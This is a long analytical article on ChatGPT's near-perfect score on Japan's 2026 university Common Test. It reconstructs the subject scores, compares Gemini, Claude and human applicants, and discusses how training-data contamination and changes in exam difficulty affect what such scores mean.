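LifePrompt and Nikkei published the results on 20 January. ChatGPT had never got full marks in any subject in LifePrompt's earlier tests, according to Japan Today's *ChatGPT gets full marks in 9 Japan unified university entrance exam subjects*, which carries the Kyodo report. ChatGPT's Human Sciences I total was 97%, up from 91% in 2025 and 66% in 2024.

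### The nine full marks

Japan Today lists mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economics among the nine. Segye Ilbo specifies that ChatGPT got full marks in both mathematics papers. Nikkei also reported full marks in basic physics, so these reports together identify six of the nine.

The other three were most likely basic chemistry, basic biology and basic earth science, which would bring the list to exactly nine. These and basic physics are short science papers worth 50 marks each, and applicants answer two of the four as one 100-mark subject. The testers evidently counted basic physics as a separate subject, so they probably did the same with the other three. Basic biology was certainly among the 15, because Gemini and Claude both got full marks in it.

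The table compares ChatGPT's scores on these papers with the final results for human applicants, which Obunsha compiled from the exam centre's figures. The centre sorts the applicants in each subject into nine bands by score, and the top band holds roughly the best 4%. The table shows all scores out of 100, so scores on 50-mark papers are doubled.

| Subject | ChatGPT's full marks | Marks on the paper | Applicants' average | Top 4% began at |
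|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics I and A | Reported | 100 | 47.2 | 82 |
| Mathematics II, B and C | Reported | 100 | 54.5 | 92 |
| Chemistry | Reported | 100 | 56.9 | 94 |
| Informatics | Reported | 100 | 56.6 | 85 |
| Civics, politics and economics | Reported | 100 | 63.6 | 91 |
| Basic physics | Reported | 50 | 69.4 | 100 |
| Basic chemistry | Probable | 50 | 57.2 | 92 |
| Basic biology | Probable | 50 | 72.9 | 100 |
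| Basic earth science | Probable | 50 | 56.3 | 86 |

Full marks are a much greater achievement in some of these subjects than in others. In basic physics, only people with full marks were in the top band, so at least about one applicant in 25 did as well as ChatGPT. In Mathematics I and A, a score of 82 was enough for the top band, so full marks must have been far rarer.

Mathematics I and A had its second-lowest average score ever. Its four sections covered sets and trigonometric ratios, quadratic functions and data analysis, geometry, and probability. Obunsha says many sections began with basic material and then asked applicants to build on it. The model's full marks are therefore good evidence that its working was reliable over many steps.

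The second mathematics paper may have become slightly easier for a model to get completely right. The number of answer boxes that applicants filled by choosing from a list rose from 45 to 66. Listed options help reveal some mistakes, because a result that matches none of them must be wrong. However, Toyo Keizai Online's *The 2026 Common Test Questions That AI Also Got Wrong* describes a separate run in which ChatGPT did not get full marks in mathematics.

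Chemistry was easier than in 2025, when its average was the lowest ever. The knowledge questions were mostly basic or standard, and no question required applicants to enter a calculated number digit by digit. Informatics was harder for human applicants than in 2025, and their average fell by almost 13 points. Obunsha suggests that longer texts and more figures left some of them short of time, although careful readers could find guidance towards the answer in the questions.

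### How the lost points add up

ChatGPT averaged 96.9 over 15 subjects, for a total of 1,453.5 points out of 1,500, so it lost 46.5. Because the average is rounded, the exact loss could be from 45.75 to 47.25. Four of the six subjects have reported scores.

| Subject | ChatGPT's score | Points lost | Applicants' average | Top 4% began at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 90 | 10 | 58.2 | 85.5 |
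| Geography | 91 | 9 | 61.9 | 86 |
| English | 96.5 | 3.5 | 58.7 | 97 in reading, 87 in listening |
| Japanese history | 97 | 3 | 62.3 | 91 |
| Two other subjects | About 90 each | About 21 in total | | |
| All six | | About 46.5 | | |

The four known scores explain 25.5 of the lost points, or 55%. The remaining 21 or so must come from the other two subjects.

ChatGPT probably scored about 90 in each of those two subjects. Japan Today reports that Japanese was its worst subject, so it should not have lost more than 10 points in either. Two scores of exactly 90 would bring the total loss to 45.5 points and the average to 96.97, which rounds to 97.0, not 96.9. Rounding elsewhere could easily explain the difference. For example, 179 marks out of 200 in Japanese is 89.5%, which a newspaper would print as 90%, and the average would then be 96.93. But if Kyodo was wrong about the worst subject,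 one of the two scores could be well below 90.

The most likely candidates are physics and world history. Physics was among the 15 subjects, since Segye Ilbo gives a physics score for Gemini, but neither it nor Japan Today lists physics among ChatGPT's full marks. World history would complete the set with geography and Japanese history. Adding these two to the nine probable full marks and the four known scores gives 15 subjects. This is a reconstruction, though, and biology and ethics could also have been on the list.

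The English result almost certainly included listening, because Nikkei reported a separate reading score of 97%. Combined with 96 in listening, that gives the overall 96.5%. The testers seem to have counted English as one subject, because counting reading and listening separately would mean that a single unnamed subject lost 17 or 18 points, far more than Japanese did.

If the reconstructed list is right, the average slightly overstates ChatGPT's performance because it weights every subject equally. The four short science papers count as four of the 15 subjects but carry only 200 of the 1,500 marks, as many as Japanese alone. ChatGPT lost about 60 marks in all, so it would have earned about 96% of the total.

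### Mistakes in Japanese

ChatGPT lost about 20 of the 200 marks in Japanese. If each answer carried about as many marks as in 2025, three mistakes could have accounted for that loss.

The 2026 paper had five sections. According to Obunsha, the first used an argumentative text, and the second a novel with related notes and a dialogue. The third centred on a text written by a pupil, with supporting material that included a diagram. The last two covered classical Japanese and classical Chinese. Neither Segye Ilbo nor Japan Today reports which sections ChatGPT lost marks in.

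Endo's explanation, quoted in Japan Today, was that the chatbot "still cannot adequately organize information written in Japanese". This is too broad to be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT got full marks in informatics and in politics and economics. Both papers were also in Japanese and required applicants to combine long texts with other material.

Something more specific to the Japanese paper must have caused the trouble. It may be the kind of judgement the paper requires. In a question about why a character in a novel falls silent, several options may be partly true, and the applicant has to choose the one the passage best supports. That choice can't be checked as firmly as a calculation. Other possible causes are the classical passages and, if the model received the pages as images, a misreading of the vertical text.

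Endo's remark fits ChatGPT's written answers on the University of Tokyo's own exam better than its answers on the Common Test, where it only had to choose among the options provided. *Rejected Two Years Ago, ChatGPT Now Scores Top in the University of Tokyo Exam* (Hwang, 2026) reported that the markers found weaknesses in how ChatGPT selected information and structured the text in its history answers.

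### Maps and graphs in geography

Geography is the only subject for which the press accounts describe the type of question missed. The errors involved telling apart the colours of the 47 prefectures and combining a map with a graph. Segye Ilbo attributes these errors to all three models but does not identify the questions that ChatGPT missed. Geography questions usually carry three or four marks, so ChatGPT probably lost its 9 marks on three questions.

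An invented example shows why such questions are difficult for a model. Suppose a map colours each prefecture according to the share of its residents who are over 65, with a different colour for each of five ranges. A graph then gives the share of over-65s and the average income for three unnamed prefectures, X, Y and Z. The applicant has to match X, Y and Z to three prefectures marked on the map. This takes several steps:

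1. Find each marked prefecture, some of which are very small on a map of the whole country.
2. Identify its colour and use the key to find the range it stands for.
3. Read the values for X, Y and Z from the graph.
4. Match each prefecture to the letter whose value falls within its range.

The first three steps depend on seeing the image accurately, and only the last, which is easy, is reasoning in the usual sense. If the model confuses two similar colours, it may swap X and Y and get the wrong answer even though its reasoning is correct. Three prefectures can be matched to three letters in six ways, so the swapped answer is likely to be among the options, and the model gets no sign of the mistake. General knowledge can sometimes help. Akita has one of Japan's oldest populations, for example, so an answer that places it in the youngest range is probably wrong.

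ChatGPT seems to lose marks on figures when the answer depends on fine visual detail or on matching details between two figures. It still scored 97 in Japanese history and 100 in politics and economics, although, according to Obunsha, all the geography, history and civics papers made heavy use of graphs, maps, photographs and other material. In the history papers, much of this material could be understood from its text or recognised from general knowledge.

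Applicants found the geography paper comparatively easy. They averaged 61.9, higher than in any of the mathematics papers or the full science papers. ChatGPT therefore beat the average applicant by only 29 points in geography, its smallest lead in any subject for which its score is known. Its largest lead was almost 53 points, in Mathematics I and A.

### Compared with other models and with applicants

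Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the same 15 subjects, and both averaged about 91%. GMT8 Press gives Gemini's average as 91.4, so it lost 129 points, nearly three times as many as ChatGPT. Both models got full marks in Mathematics I and A, basic biology, and politics and economics. Gemini was weak in physics (81) and geography (82), and Claude scored only 72 in geography. But both were two to three times faster than ChatGPT, taking about 4 to 20 minutes per subject from receiving the questions to finishing the answers. In Segye Ilbo, Endo advised using OpenAI's models for finance and legal work, where precision matters, and the other two for quick tasks such as summarising documents. The exam is only limited evidence for this, since it tests neither kind of work.

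All three models scored far above the average applicant. Kawaijuku expected applicants to average about 60%, according to Segye Ilbo. Toyo Keizai Online puts ChatGPT's lead at about 39 points, which implies an average near 58. The final applicant averages for the 15 subjects the testers most likely used have a mean of 58.8 when each subject is converted to 100 points, which is close to both figures.

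The 58.8 figure combines the results of different groups, because science applicants mostly take the full physics and chemistry papers and humanities applicants mostly take the short ones. Obunsha also calculates an average for a set of seven papers worth 900 marks, giving more weight to the subjects that more people took. On that measure, applicants scored 56.6%, down from 59.5% in 2025.

Toyo Keizai Online concludes that AI now greatly exceeds people in the abilities the Common Test is meant to measure. A comparison with the average is weak support for this, because about half a million applicants of very different ability take the exam. The top band is a stricter standard, and ChatGPT reached it in every subject for which its score is known. Its 97 in English reading was the lowest score in the band, so thousands of applicants matched or beat it on that paper. Far fewer people could have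 reached the top band in every subject, even if the timetable had allowed them to take them all.

The bands also show how the other models' low scores compared with applicants' scores. Physics had its lowest average ever, 45.6, and Gemini's 81 was just enough for the top 4%. Its 82 in geography was one point higher but fell in a lower band. Claude's 72 in geography was above average but only in the fourth band from the top, so at least 20% of applicants probably did better.

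Kawaijuku estimated that a Common Test score of 89%, or 890 out of 1,000 marks, would give an applicant to Human Sciences I an even chance of admission in 2026. ChatGPT scored 97%, or about 970 marks. That was about 80 marks above Kawaijuku's estimate and several hundred above the average.

Japanese history with politics and economics, the pair of subjects that would bring ChatGPT's total to exactly 970, was also the most common pair in 2026. Obunsha counts 49,794 people who took it, or 39.2% of those who took two subjects from that group. If LifePrompt used this pair, its choice suited ChatGPT but was also ordinary for applicants nationwide.

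Kawaijuku's estimate that a score of 89% gives an even chance of admission applies to people, who still have to take the university's own written exam. Estimates of this kind rely on applicants with high Common Test scores tending to do well on that exam too. A model may not follow this pattern, because the gap between its ability to choose the right option and its ability to write a good essay can be much larger than a well-prepared applicant's. A model's score of 97% therefore doesn't mean it would be almost certain to get in.

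## Why does a new exam limit the chance that a model has seen the questions?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Thinking on 11 December 2025, five weeks before applicants sat the 2026 exam, so the model could not have scored 97% by training on published copies of the questions and answers. Earlier papers may still have helped, because the training data almost certainly included many of them and a new question can closely resemble an old one.

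### How a published question raises a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It usually happens by accident. After each Common Test, newspapers and cram schools post the questions online with the official answers and worked solutions, and developers may collect these pages along with the huge amounts of other web text they use to train their models. Training adjusts the model to predict that text, so if several pages show the same question followed by "answer: 3", the model becomes more likely to answer 3 when given that question. It can then get the marks without working out the answer, so its score partly measures recall.

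The training text may contain an exam question in different words. The earlier example asked for the lowest point of the curve y = x² − 6x + 5, which is (3, −4). A paraphrase might ask which value of x makes x² − 6x + 5 smallest, and how small the expression gets. Anyone who has learned the answer to one can answer the other. Researchers call such a paraphrase a semantic duplicate. A practice question might instead ask for the lowest point of y = x² − 8x + 7, which is (4, −9). A model that recalled that answer would get the exam question wrong, so it has to apply the method to new numbers.

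Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, mostly by searching for matching strings of words or characters. This catches exact copies but few paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found semantic duplicates for about 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. When they applied the filters that developers had described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

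A Japanese exam question translated into English would probably get past these filters too, so a tester who uses an old exam can't assume the developer has removed it. A new exam has no published copies to remove.

### Release dates and knowledge cutoffs

Two dates help show whether a model could have trained on an exam. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, the model's training data contains little or nothing. The release date is when the developer made the model available.

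A model's release date gives firmer protection than its training cutoff, because a developer can't train a model on text that appears only after the model is finished. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they have to rely on the cutoff the developer reports. That cutoff also tends to describe the main stage of training, and later stages may use some newer material.

The table lists both dates for each exam. The cutoffs come from OpenAI's reference pages for the models, *GPT-5.2* for 2026 and *o1* for 2025.

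| LifePrompt's run | Exam | Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Was the exam later than both dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Probably 14–15 January 2023 | Probably GPT-4 | September 2021 | March 2023 | No, only later than the cutoff |
| January 2024 | 13–14 January 2024 | Most likely GPT-4, original or Turbo | September 2021 or April 2023 | March or November 2023 | Yes |
| January 2025 | 18–19 January 2025 | Almost certainly o1 | 1 October 2023 | December 2024 | Yes |
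| January 2026 | 17–18 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 31 August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | Yes |

The evidence is clearest for the 2026 test, because the name of the ChatGPT model is certain. The exam took place four and a half months after that model's training cutoff. Google and Anthropic released Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, before the exam, so those models are also unlikely to have seen the questions.

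The argument assumes that nobody leaked the questions, which are finished well before January, and that OpenAI did not update the model with them between the exam and the test. There is no sign of a leak. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of such an update minimal for their own tests of AI models on new mathematics contests, because they run the models within hours or days, while developers need much longer to train on new data. LifePrompt published its results two days after the exam, so an update is not a realistic worry there either.

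ChatGPT's mistakes in 2026 also suggest that it was trying to solve the questions rather than recalling memorised answers. All three models had trouble with the colours on a map of the prefectures. A model that remembered the number of the correct option would not have needed to read the map. This is only supporting evidence, because a model can remember some answers and not others.

The margin is even wider for the 2025 exam, which took place more than 15 months after o1's cutoff and about six weeks after the full model's release. The model's cutoff also falls before the January 2024 exam, so LifePrompt could have given o1 that paper too and compared it with GPT-4 on identical questions. Only the cutoff would have limited the chance that o1 had seen those questions, because the full model came out after that exam.

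It is uncertain which of two models was used in the January 2024 run, but this hardly affects the argument because both had training cutoffs and release dates before the exam.

The July 2023 run is different because the exam was already six months old. A timeline from Japan's education ministry, MEXT (2025), dates GPT-4's result on the US bar exam to March 2023, the month OpenAI released the model. The January questions had been public for about two months by then, so the release date can't rule out that GPT-4 saw them in training. The argument that it didn't depends only on the model's training cutoff.

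GPT-4's training data cutoff was September 2021, more than a year before the exam, so the model is unlikely to have seen the questions. But OpenAI acknowledged that the training data also contained a small amount of more recent material, so nobody outside the company can rule it out. The risk is about the same if LifePrompt used GPT-3.5 instead, since that model had the same cutoff. The July run has no reported score, so the yearly comparison does not depend on it.

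### Why the tester also has to block search

Using a new exam limits only what a model could have learned in training. LifePrompt also blocked search, Kyodo reported in the Inquirer, so the model could not look up answers that appeared online afterwards. Blocking search would not be enough with an old exam, because the model might already have learned the answers.

These dates are also why LifePrompt can't keep using the same exam. The January 2025 exam was new to o1, but it had been public for seven months by GPT-5.2's cutoff. If GPT-5.2 scored 99% on it, some of the marks might come from recall, and readers couldn't tell how many from the score alone.

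OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, and 99.4% on the February 2025 edition of HMMT, a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. Both contests took place about six months before the model's cutoff, so its training data could include the questions. The scores may still be fully deserved, since GPT-5.2 is very good at mathematics.

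The same problem affects part of an earlier result, GPT-4's 91.3 out of 100 in English reading, which comes from a 2024 article that Chisato Saida co-wrote. Two of the three exam papers in that test were from early 2021, before GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff, so the model could have trained on them. The third was from 2022, after the cutoff. An average over all three mixes possibly contaminated scores with a cleaner one.

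### How much can contamination add?

Researchers have measured the effect in several ways, with results ranging from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points, and a few higher. The results differ partly because of the models and partly because of the methods.

One way to check whether a model has learned a test's answers is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. GSM8k is a public set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private. A model that had merely learned the old answers should do worse on the new problems.

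This comparison works only if the old and new problems are equally difficult. Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. People chose correctly 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other participants solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was perhaps slightly easier.

Some models still did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had memorised some of those problems. But the best models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

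Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Their evidence is that the largest model from the French developer Mistral was the only one in its family without a drop. Mistral had no obvious reason to clean the training data for that model alone.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, and school arithmetic is much easier than the Common Test. But the result is still relevant to LifePrompt's first runs, because GPT-4 was among the models tested. Even if GPT-4 had seen some of the January 2023 questions by July, that might have affected its score only slightly.

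Balunovic and colleagues got less reassuring results in contest mathematics when they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT. The 2024 questions had been online for about a year when the 2025 contests took place.

One year's exam may be harder than another's, so the comparison used human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, a model that does as well as the top 10% of people on the new exam should do about as well as the top 10% on the old one. On AIME, many models beat this prediction on the old exam, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, and QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by about 40. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, probably because that contest is less well known and appears less often in training data.

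These figures are imprecise because each paper has only 30 questions, and the 2024 questions might have suited AI models better than they suited people. But that would not easily explain why the gap was so much larger for the more famous contest. Contamination probably accounts for a good part of it.

The largest recent comparison, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026), found much less inflation. It analysed the answers of 47 public models to four old benchmarks, with each question in its original wording and as a paraphrase that tested the same skill. A model that had memorised the original should do better on it than on the paraphrase.

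They checked the method on small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions:

| What the model trained on | Extra accuracy on the original wording, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the benchmark's official practice questions | −1.2 |
| The test questions, in a single pass | 6.2 |
| The test questions, in the standard setup | 18.7 |
| Paraphrases of the test questions | −9.1 |

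Deliberate leaks had a large effect, but among the 47 public models the median effect was zero, and 95% of the measured effects were 3.5 points or less. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8k. The ranking of the models hardly changed when Xiao and Cheng scored them on the paraphrases instead.

The study's title overstates its findings about the public models. Its clear evidence of inflated scores comes from models that researchers contaminated on purpose. Xiao and Cheng also compared each model with a version of Llama 2 that they treated as clean, so they would not have detected any inflation that Llama 2 shared.

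The method also can't detect every kind of contamination. As the last row of the table shows, it missed models that had trained on the paraphrases, because they did better on the wording they had learned. Xiao and Cheng could detect this only by adding a set of completely new questions. The method would also miss the benefit of ordinary practice, which should help about equally with the original and paraphrased wordings. The public models were older ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, not reasoning models like GPT-5.2 Thinking.

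*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compared models under clean and deliberately noisy conditions. Noise should not systematically improve a score, but many models scored higher under noisy conditions, by widely varying amounts. If contamination caused these gains, two models with the same benchmark score may not deserve the same confidence.

None of these studies gives a number that a tester could subtract from a score on an old exam to correct for contamination. Contamination might add nothing to one model's score and 20 points to another's. ChatGPT's score rose by only about six points between the 2025 and 2026 exams, and contamination could easily have caused a rise that size if LifePrompt had reused an old exam.

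### New questions can resemble old ones

A new exam can still contain questions similar to older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of 2025 maths contest problems and found similar questions for 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 in HMMT 2025. Contest organisers check their problems for originality, but they can't know every question posted on a forum.

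Some matches are closer than others. The first AIME problem asks for the sum of the number bases b above 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base b, these two numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. An almost identical question on Quora asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56 in both problems. A model that had learned the Quora answer would only have to pick out the bases above 9 and add them up.

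The fifth problem is a much looser match. The AIME problem is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once, while the older question is about five-digit numbers that use the digits from 1 to 5. A model could learn a useful method from the older question, but not the answer.

Balunovic and colleagues concluded that the matches were mostly for easier problems and did not affect the overall results. Results from OpenAI's o1, which was released before the contest, support this. The model scored 81.7% on AIME 2025 over four attempts at each problem, so even if it got all eight matched problems right every time, it must have scored 75% on the other 22.

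Suppose questions with close matches online made up the same share of marks in the Common Test as in AIME, about 27%, and ChatGPT got all of them right. To average 96.9 overall, it would still have needed about 96% on the rest. Even if two thirds of the marks came from such questions, it would have needed about 91% on the rest. Nobody seems to have searched for matches to the 2026 questions, but a share that high is implausible for an exam with so many new passages and figures.

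### Past papers, set formats and known texts

Past papers are a more common source of help than near-copies. The exam and its predecessor, the National Center Test, go back to 1990, and their questions and answers are easy to find online. Textbooks, mock exams and practice books cover the same curriculum. Much of this material is probably in the training data of every major model.

The exam also keeps many of its formats from year to year. Learn-S, a publisher of school materials in the Benesse group, said in 2023 that the Common Test typically combines several sources, uses topics from everyday life and sets questions in scenes of pupils studying. Training on hundreds of such questions prepares a model to give the kind of answer they require.

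Practice can help even with new topics. The 2025 paper in Mathematics I and A included hypothesis testing for the first time. According to the cram school Kyoshin's *Review of Common Test Mathematics I and A* (2025), applicants who had worked through the official sample questions or practice books could handle it well. The exam centre had published those sample questions in November 2022, almost a year before o1's cutoff, so they could have been in o1's training data, although the exam itself came too late to be included.

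Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much a model can gain from this sort of practice. They split three benchmarks in half, gave Olmo 3 extra training on material related to one half, and tested it on the other. This is fairly close to training on past exams and then taking a new one.

| Extra training | MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | MBPP (short Python tasks) |
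|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies of the first half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates of the first half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Similar text that did not duplicate any question | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

The gains on MuSR were very large, even though the model had not trained on the questions in the second half. The gains on the other benchmarks were smaller or absent, and some training made the model worse. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data contained about half of that benchmark.

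In a more realistic version of the experiment, each question in the first half of MuSR had four semantic duplicates among 10,000 training examples. This was the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's real training data. Three small models scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the second half than they did after the same training without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because it got worse when trained without the duplicates.

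The Common Test probably falls somewhere between these cases. MuSR problems share a template, so learning to solve some of them helps a lot with the others. Routine questions about quadratic functions may be similar, but knowing last year's answers helps little with a question about a new passage or an unfamiliar graph.

Practice may still help a model when the questions are not duplicates. The last row of the table does not rule this out, because Olmo 3's training data contained nothing much like a MuSR problem. Past Common Test papers are much closer to the next exam than anything in that data was to MuSR.

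Training on past papers alone does not explain ChatGPT's score well. GPT-4 could also have trained on three decades of them, yet ChatGPT scored only 66% in January 2024. Newer models may have trained on more exam-style questions, because developers now use many problems with known answers. Some of the rise could come from this training, but it is impossible to say how much without seeing the training data.

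The Japanese paper raises a slightly different problem, because its passages usually come from existing works. A classical text may be available online with a modern translation and a commentary. A model trained on a whole novel may also be able to draw on the story's ending or on what critics have written about a character. Learn-S notes that the exam often uses material that is new to pupils, but a model may still have trained on it.

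If a model's training data included the text a passage comes from, that could help it rule out a wrong option. It would not provide the answer key, because the questions about the passage are new. Japanese was also ChatGPT's weakest subject in 2026, so any earlier exposure to the texts was not enough for full marks.

### Applicants practise too

Human applicants also use past papers, which they can find online, buy in books or work through at a cram school. In its advice about the 2025 mathematics paper, Kyoshin assumes that serious applicants will practise. If practising with past papers made a score invalid, almost every applicant's score would be invalid.

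This is a good answer to the charge that ChatGPT had an unfair advantage, even though a model can get far more practice than an applicant. An applicant might work through ten years of papers, while a model's training data could include every paper since 1990 and thousands of questions from other exams. But people don't usually accuse an applicant of cheating for having practised more than the others.

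Using a new exam does less to settle what the score means. Applicants who practise for the Common Test also learn mathematics, history and English that they can use elsewhere, and universities rely on this when they use the scores. A model might instead become very good at this kind of exam without improving as much at other tasks in the same subjects.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. After the extra training, Olmo 3 did much better on unseen MuSR questions, but its score on True Detective, a separate set of mystery puzzles, stayed at about 28%. This is only weak evidence, because guessing would give about 24% and the test may have been too hard for the model. The benefit did carry over in programming, where training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions raised the model's score on a separate test from 55.3% to 67.0%.

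A tester could find out which pattern applies to ChatGPT by giving it another new exam on the same school subjects, in a format with few past papers. Similar scores on both exams would suggest that the model had learned the subjects well enough to use them in an unfamiliar format. If the two exams were equally difficult, a much lower score on the unfamiliar one would suggest that practice with the Common Test had helped a great deal.

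Shallow generalisation may not matter much to a company that wants AI for routine work. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be useful even if it does well mainly on tasks similar to those in its training data. Shallow generalisation matters more for Endo's claim that anyone can now cheaply hire a mind of University of Tokyo standard, because much of the work a company would give such a person has no equivalent of 30 years of past exam papers.

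## How far can the scores be compared across years and testers?

ChatGPT's scores of 66, 91 and 97% came from three different models on three exams. Changes in the exam's difficulty could explain only about a tenth of the first rise and probably none of the second. Smaller differences, such as the exact number of full marks or the order of two models that both score near 100, are much less reliable.

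### Marks are not a fixed scale

A mark on the Common Test can be easier to earn in one year than in the next. In physics, applicants averaged 59.0 in 2025 and 45.6 in 2026, according to Obunsha, so a score of 60 was about average in the first year and well above average in the second. The chemistry average rose from 45.3 to 56.9. The exam centre can adjust marks when subjects in the same year turn out very unequal, but it did not do so in either year, and the adjustment would not have made scores comparable between years.

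The 2025 exam also differed from the 2024 exam in its structure, because it was the first to follow the new curriculum. Ishii describes several changes:

- The Japanese paper gained a third section on modern texts and ten more minutes, besides having fewer options per question.
- The second mathematics paper took in another course, Mathematics C, and grew from 60 to 70 minutes.
- The history papers added material from a new course that combines modern Japanese and world history.
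- Informatics was a new paper worth 100 marks.

Applicants did not all take the same papers that year. The education ministry counted 70,814 applicants who had studied under the old curriculum, and the exam centre offered them transitional papers.

It is possible to build a scale that keeps its meaning from year to year. For its 2026 survey of school pupils, the education ministry published bands based on item response theory alongside the usual accuracy figures. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

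1 / (1 + e^(d − a)),

where a is the test-taker's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and at two units it is 88%.

To put two exams on one scale, a tester needs some questions or test-takers that appear in both. The Common Test uses new questions each year, and applicants who retake it have usually spent the year studying. An unchanged AI model could serve as the shared test-taker, because it learns nothing between the two exams.

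### Did the exam get easier?

If an easier exam had caused ChatGPT's rise, applicants' scores should have risen too. The table compares ChatGPT's total with Obunsha's weighted average for all applicants. The last column adds up the official averages for the subjects a humanities applicant might take: Japanese, English, two mathematics papers, Japanese history, geography, basic chemistry, basic biology and, from 2025, informatics.

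| Exam | ChatGPT's Human Sciences I total | Applicants, Obunsha's weighted average | Applicants, humanities set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 66% | 57.7% | 58.4% |
| 2025 | 91% | 59.5% | 59.3% |
| 2026 | 97% | 56.6% | 58.1% |

Applicants' averages rose by one or two points in 2025, while ChatGPT's score rose by more than 24. Most of the rise in Obunsha's average came from informatics, where applicants averaged about 69 in its first year. Without informatics, the 2025 average would have been about 58.3%, 0.6 points above the 2024 average.

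The 2024 exam was not unusually hard either. Obunsha's *The 2024 Common Test Results in Full* (2024) reports that average scores rose that year for the second year in a row.

The largest estimate of the 2025 change comes from a Benesse chart, where the expected average for humanities applicants rises from 59.6% to 62.0%. In the formula above, that equals making every question about 0.1 units easier. A model that scored 66% in 2024 would then have scored about 68 or 69% in 2025. Even if the change had been three times as large, the model would have scored only about 73%.

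This calculation is rough because it treats the whole exam as if it were one question. It also assumes that a change that helps people helps a model equally, which may not be true. Two of the 2025 changes could have helped a model in particular, but neither could have added much:

- **Fewer options in Japanese.** Suppose a model knew the answers to half the questions and guessed the rest. It would average 60% with five options and 62.5% with four. That is 5 marks out of 200, or half a point on the overall total.
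- **Informatics.** If ChatGPT got full marks in this paper in 2025, its score on the other 900 marks was still almost 90%. The new subject therefore added at most about one point.

In 2026, applicants' averages fell while ChatGPT's score rose by about six points. Applied to Obunsha's figures, the same formula suggests that the 2025 model would have scored about 90% on the 2026 exam, compared with 91% on the 2025 exam. The yearly scores may therefore slightly understate the improvement from 2025 to 2026.

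Human averages are a weaker guide here, because questions that are hard for people are not always hard for a model. According to Obunsha, the question with the lowest accuracy in the main 2026 papers was in Mathematics I and A, and only 2.68% of applicants got it right. LifePrompt reported that ChatGPT got full marks on that paper. Fumihiko Kimura's *Mathematics 2026* (2026), an analysis by a Kawaijuku mathematics lecturer, classifies the trigonometry part of the same section as a type that can leave the approach almost entirely to the applicant. Applicants averaged 9.1 out of 20 on it.

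ChatGPT lost many marks in Japanese and geography, so changes in the difficulty of those papers would affect its total more than changes in the others. In 2026, applicants' average fell by 5 points on a 100-point scale in Japanese and rose by 4 in geography. If the same things are hard for a model as for people, ChatGPT lost some marks in Japanese that it would have won a year earlier. But its errors on coloured maps suggest that different things are often hard for it.

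### Old and new models on the same paper

The best way to tell whether higher scores come from better models or easier exams is to give several generations of models the same new exam, with the same instructions and tools. LifePrompt has reported only how each year's models did on that year's exam.

| Model | 2024 exam | 2025 exam | 2026 exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (most likely) | 66% | No reported score | No reported score |
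| o1 (almost certainly) | No reported score | 91% | No reported score |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No reported score | No reported score | 97% |

Each column has scores from different models on the same exam, so comparing them would show how much the models had improved. To see how much the exam had changed, one would compare scores within a row, where the model stays the same.

The three cells above the diagonal are the useful ones to fill. They pair an older model with a newer exam, so the model can't have trained on the questions. The cells below the diagonal pair a newer model with an exam that has been public for a year or more, so the model may have trained on it. Testers can't wait indefinitely to fill the useful cells, because AI companies eventually withdraw old models.

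LifePrompt does not appear to have done this. The Straits Times reports that it also used only the newest OpenAI model each year on the University of Tokyo's own exam. Asia Business Daily describes the three models in the April 2026 study as each company's most advanced. The January 2026 test also compared current models from different companies.

These tests allow a fair comparison between companies within one year, at least in terms of difficulty. In January 2024, OpenAI's model scored 23 points higher than Google's on the same exam. In January 2026, its lead was between five and six points.

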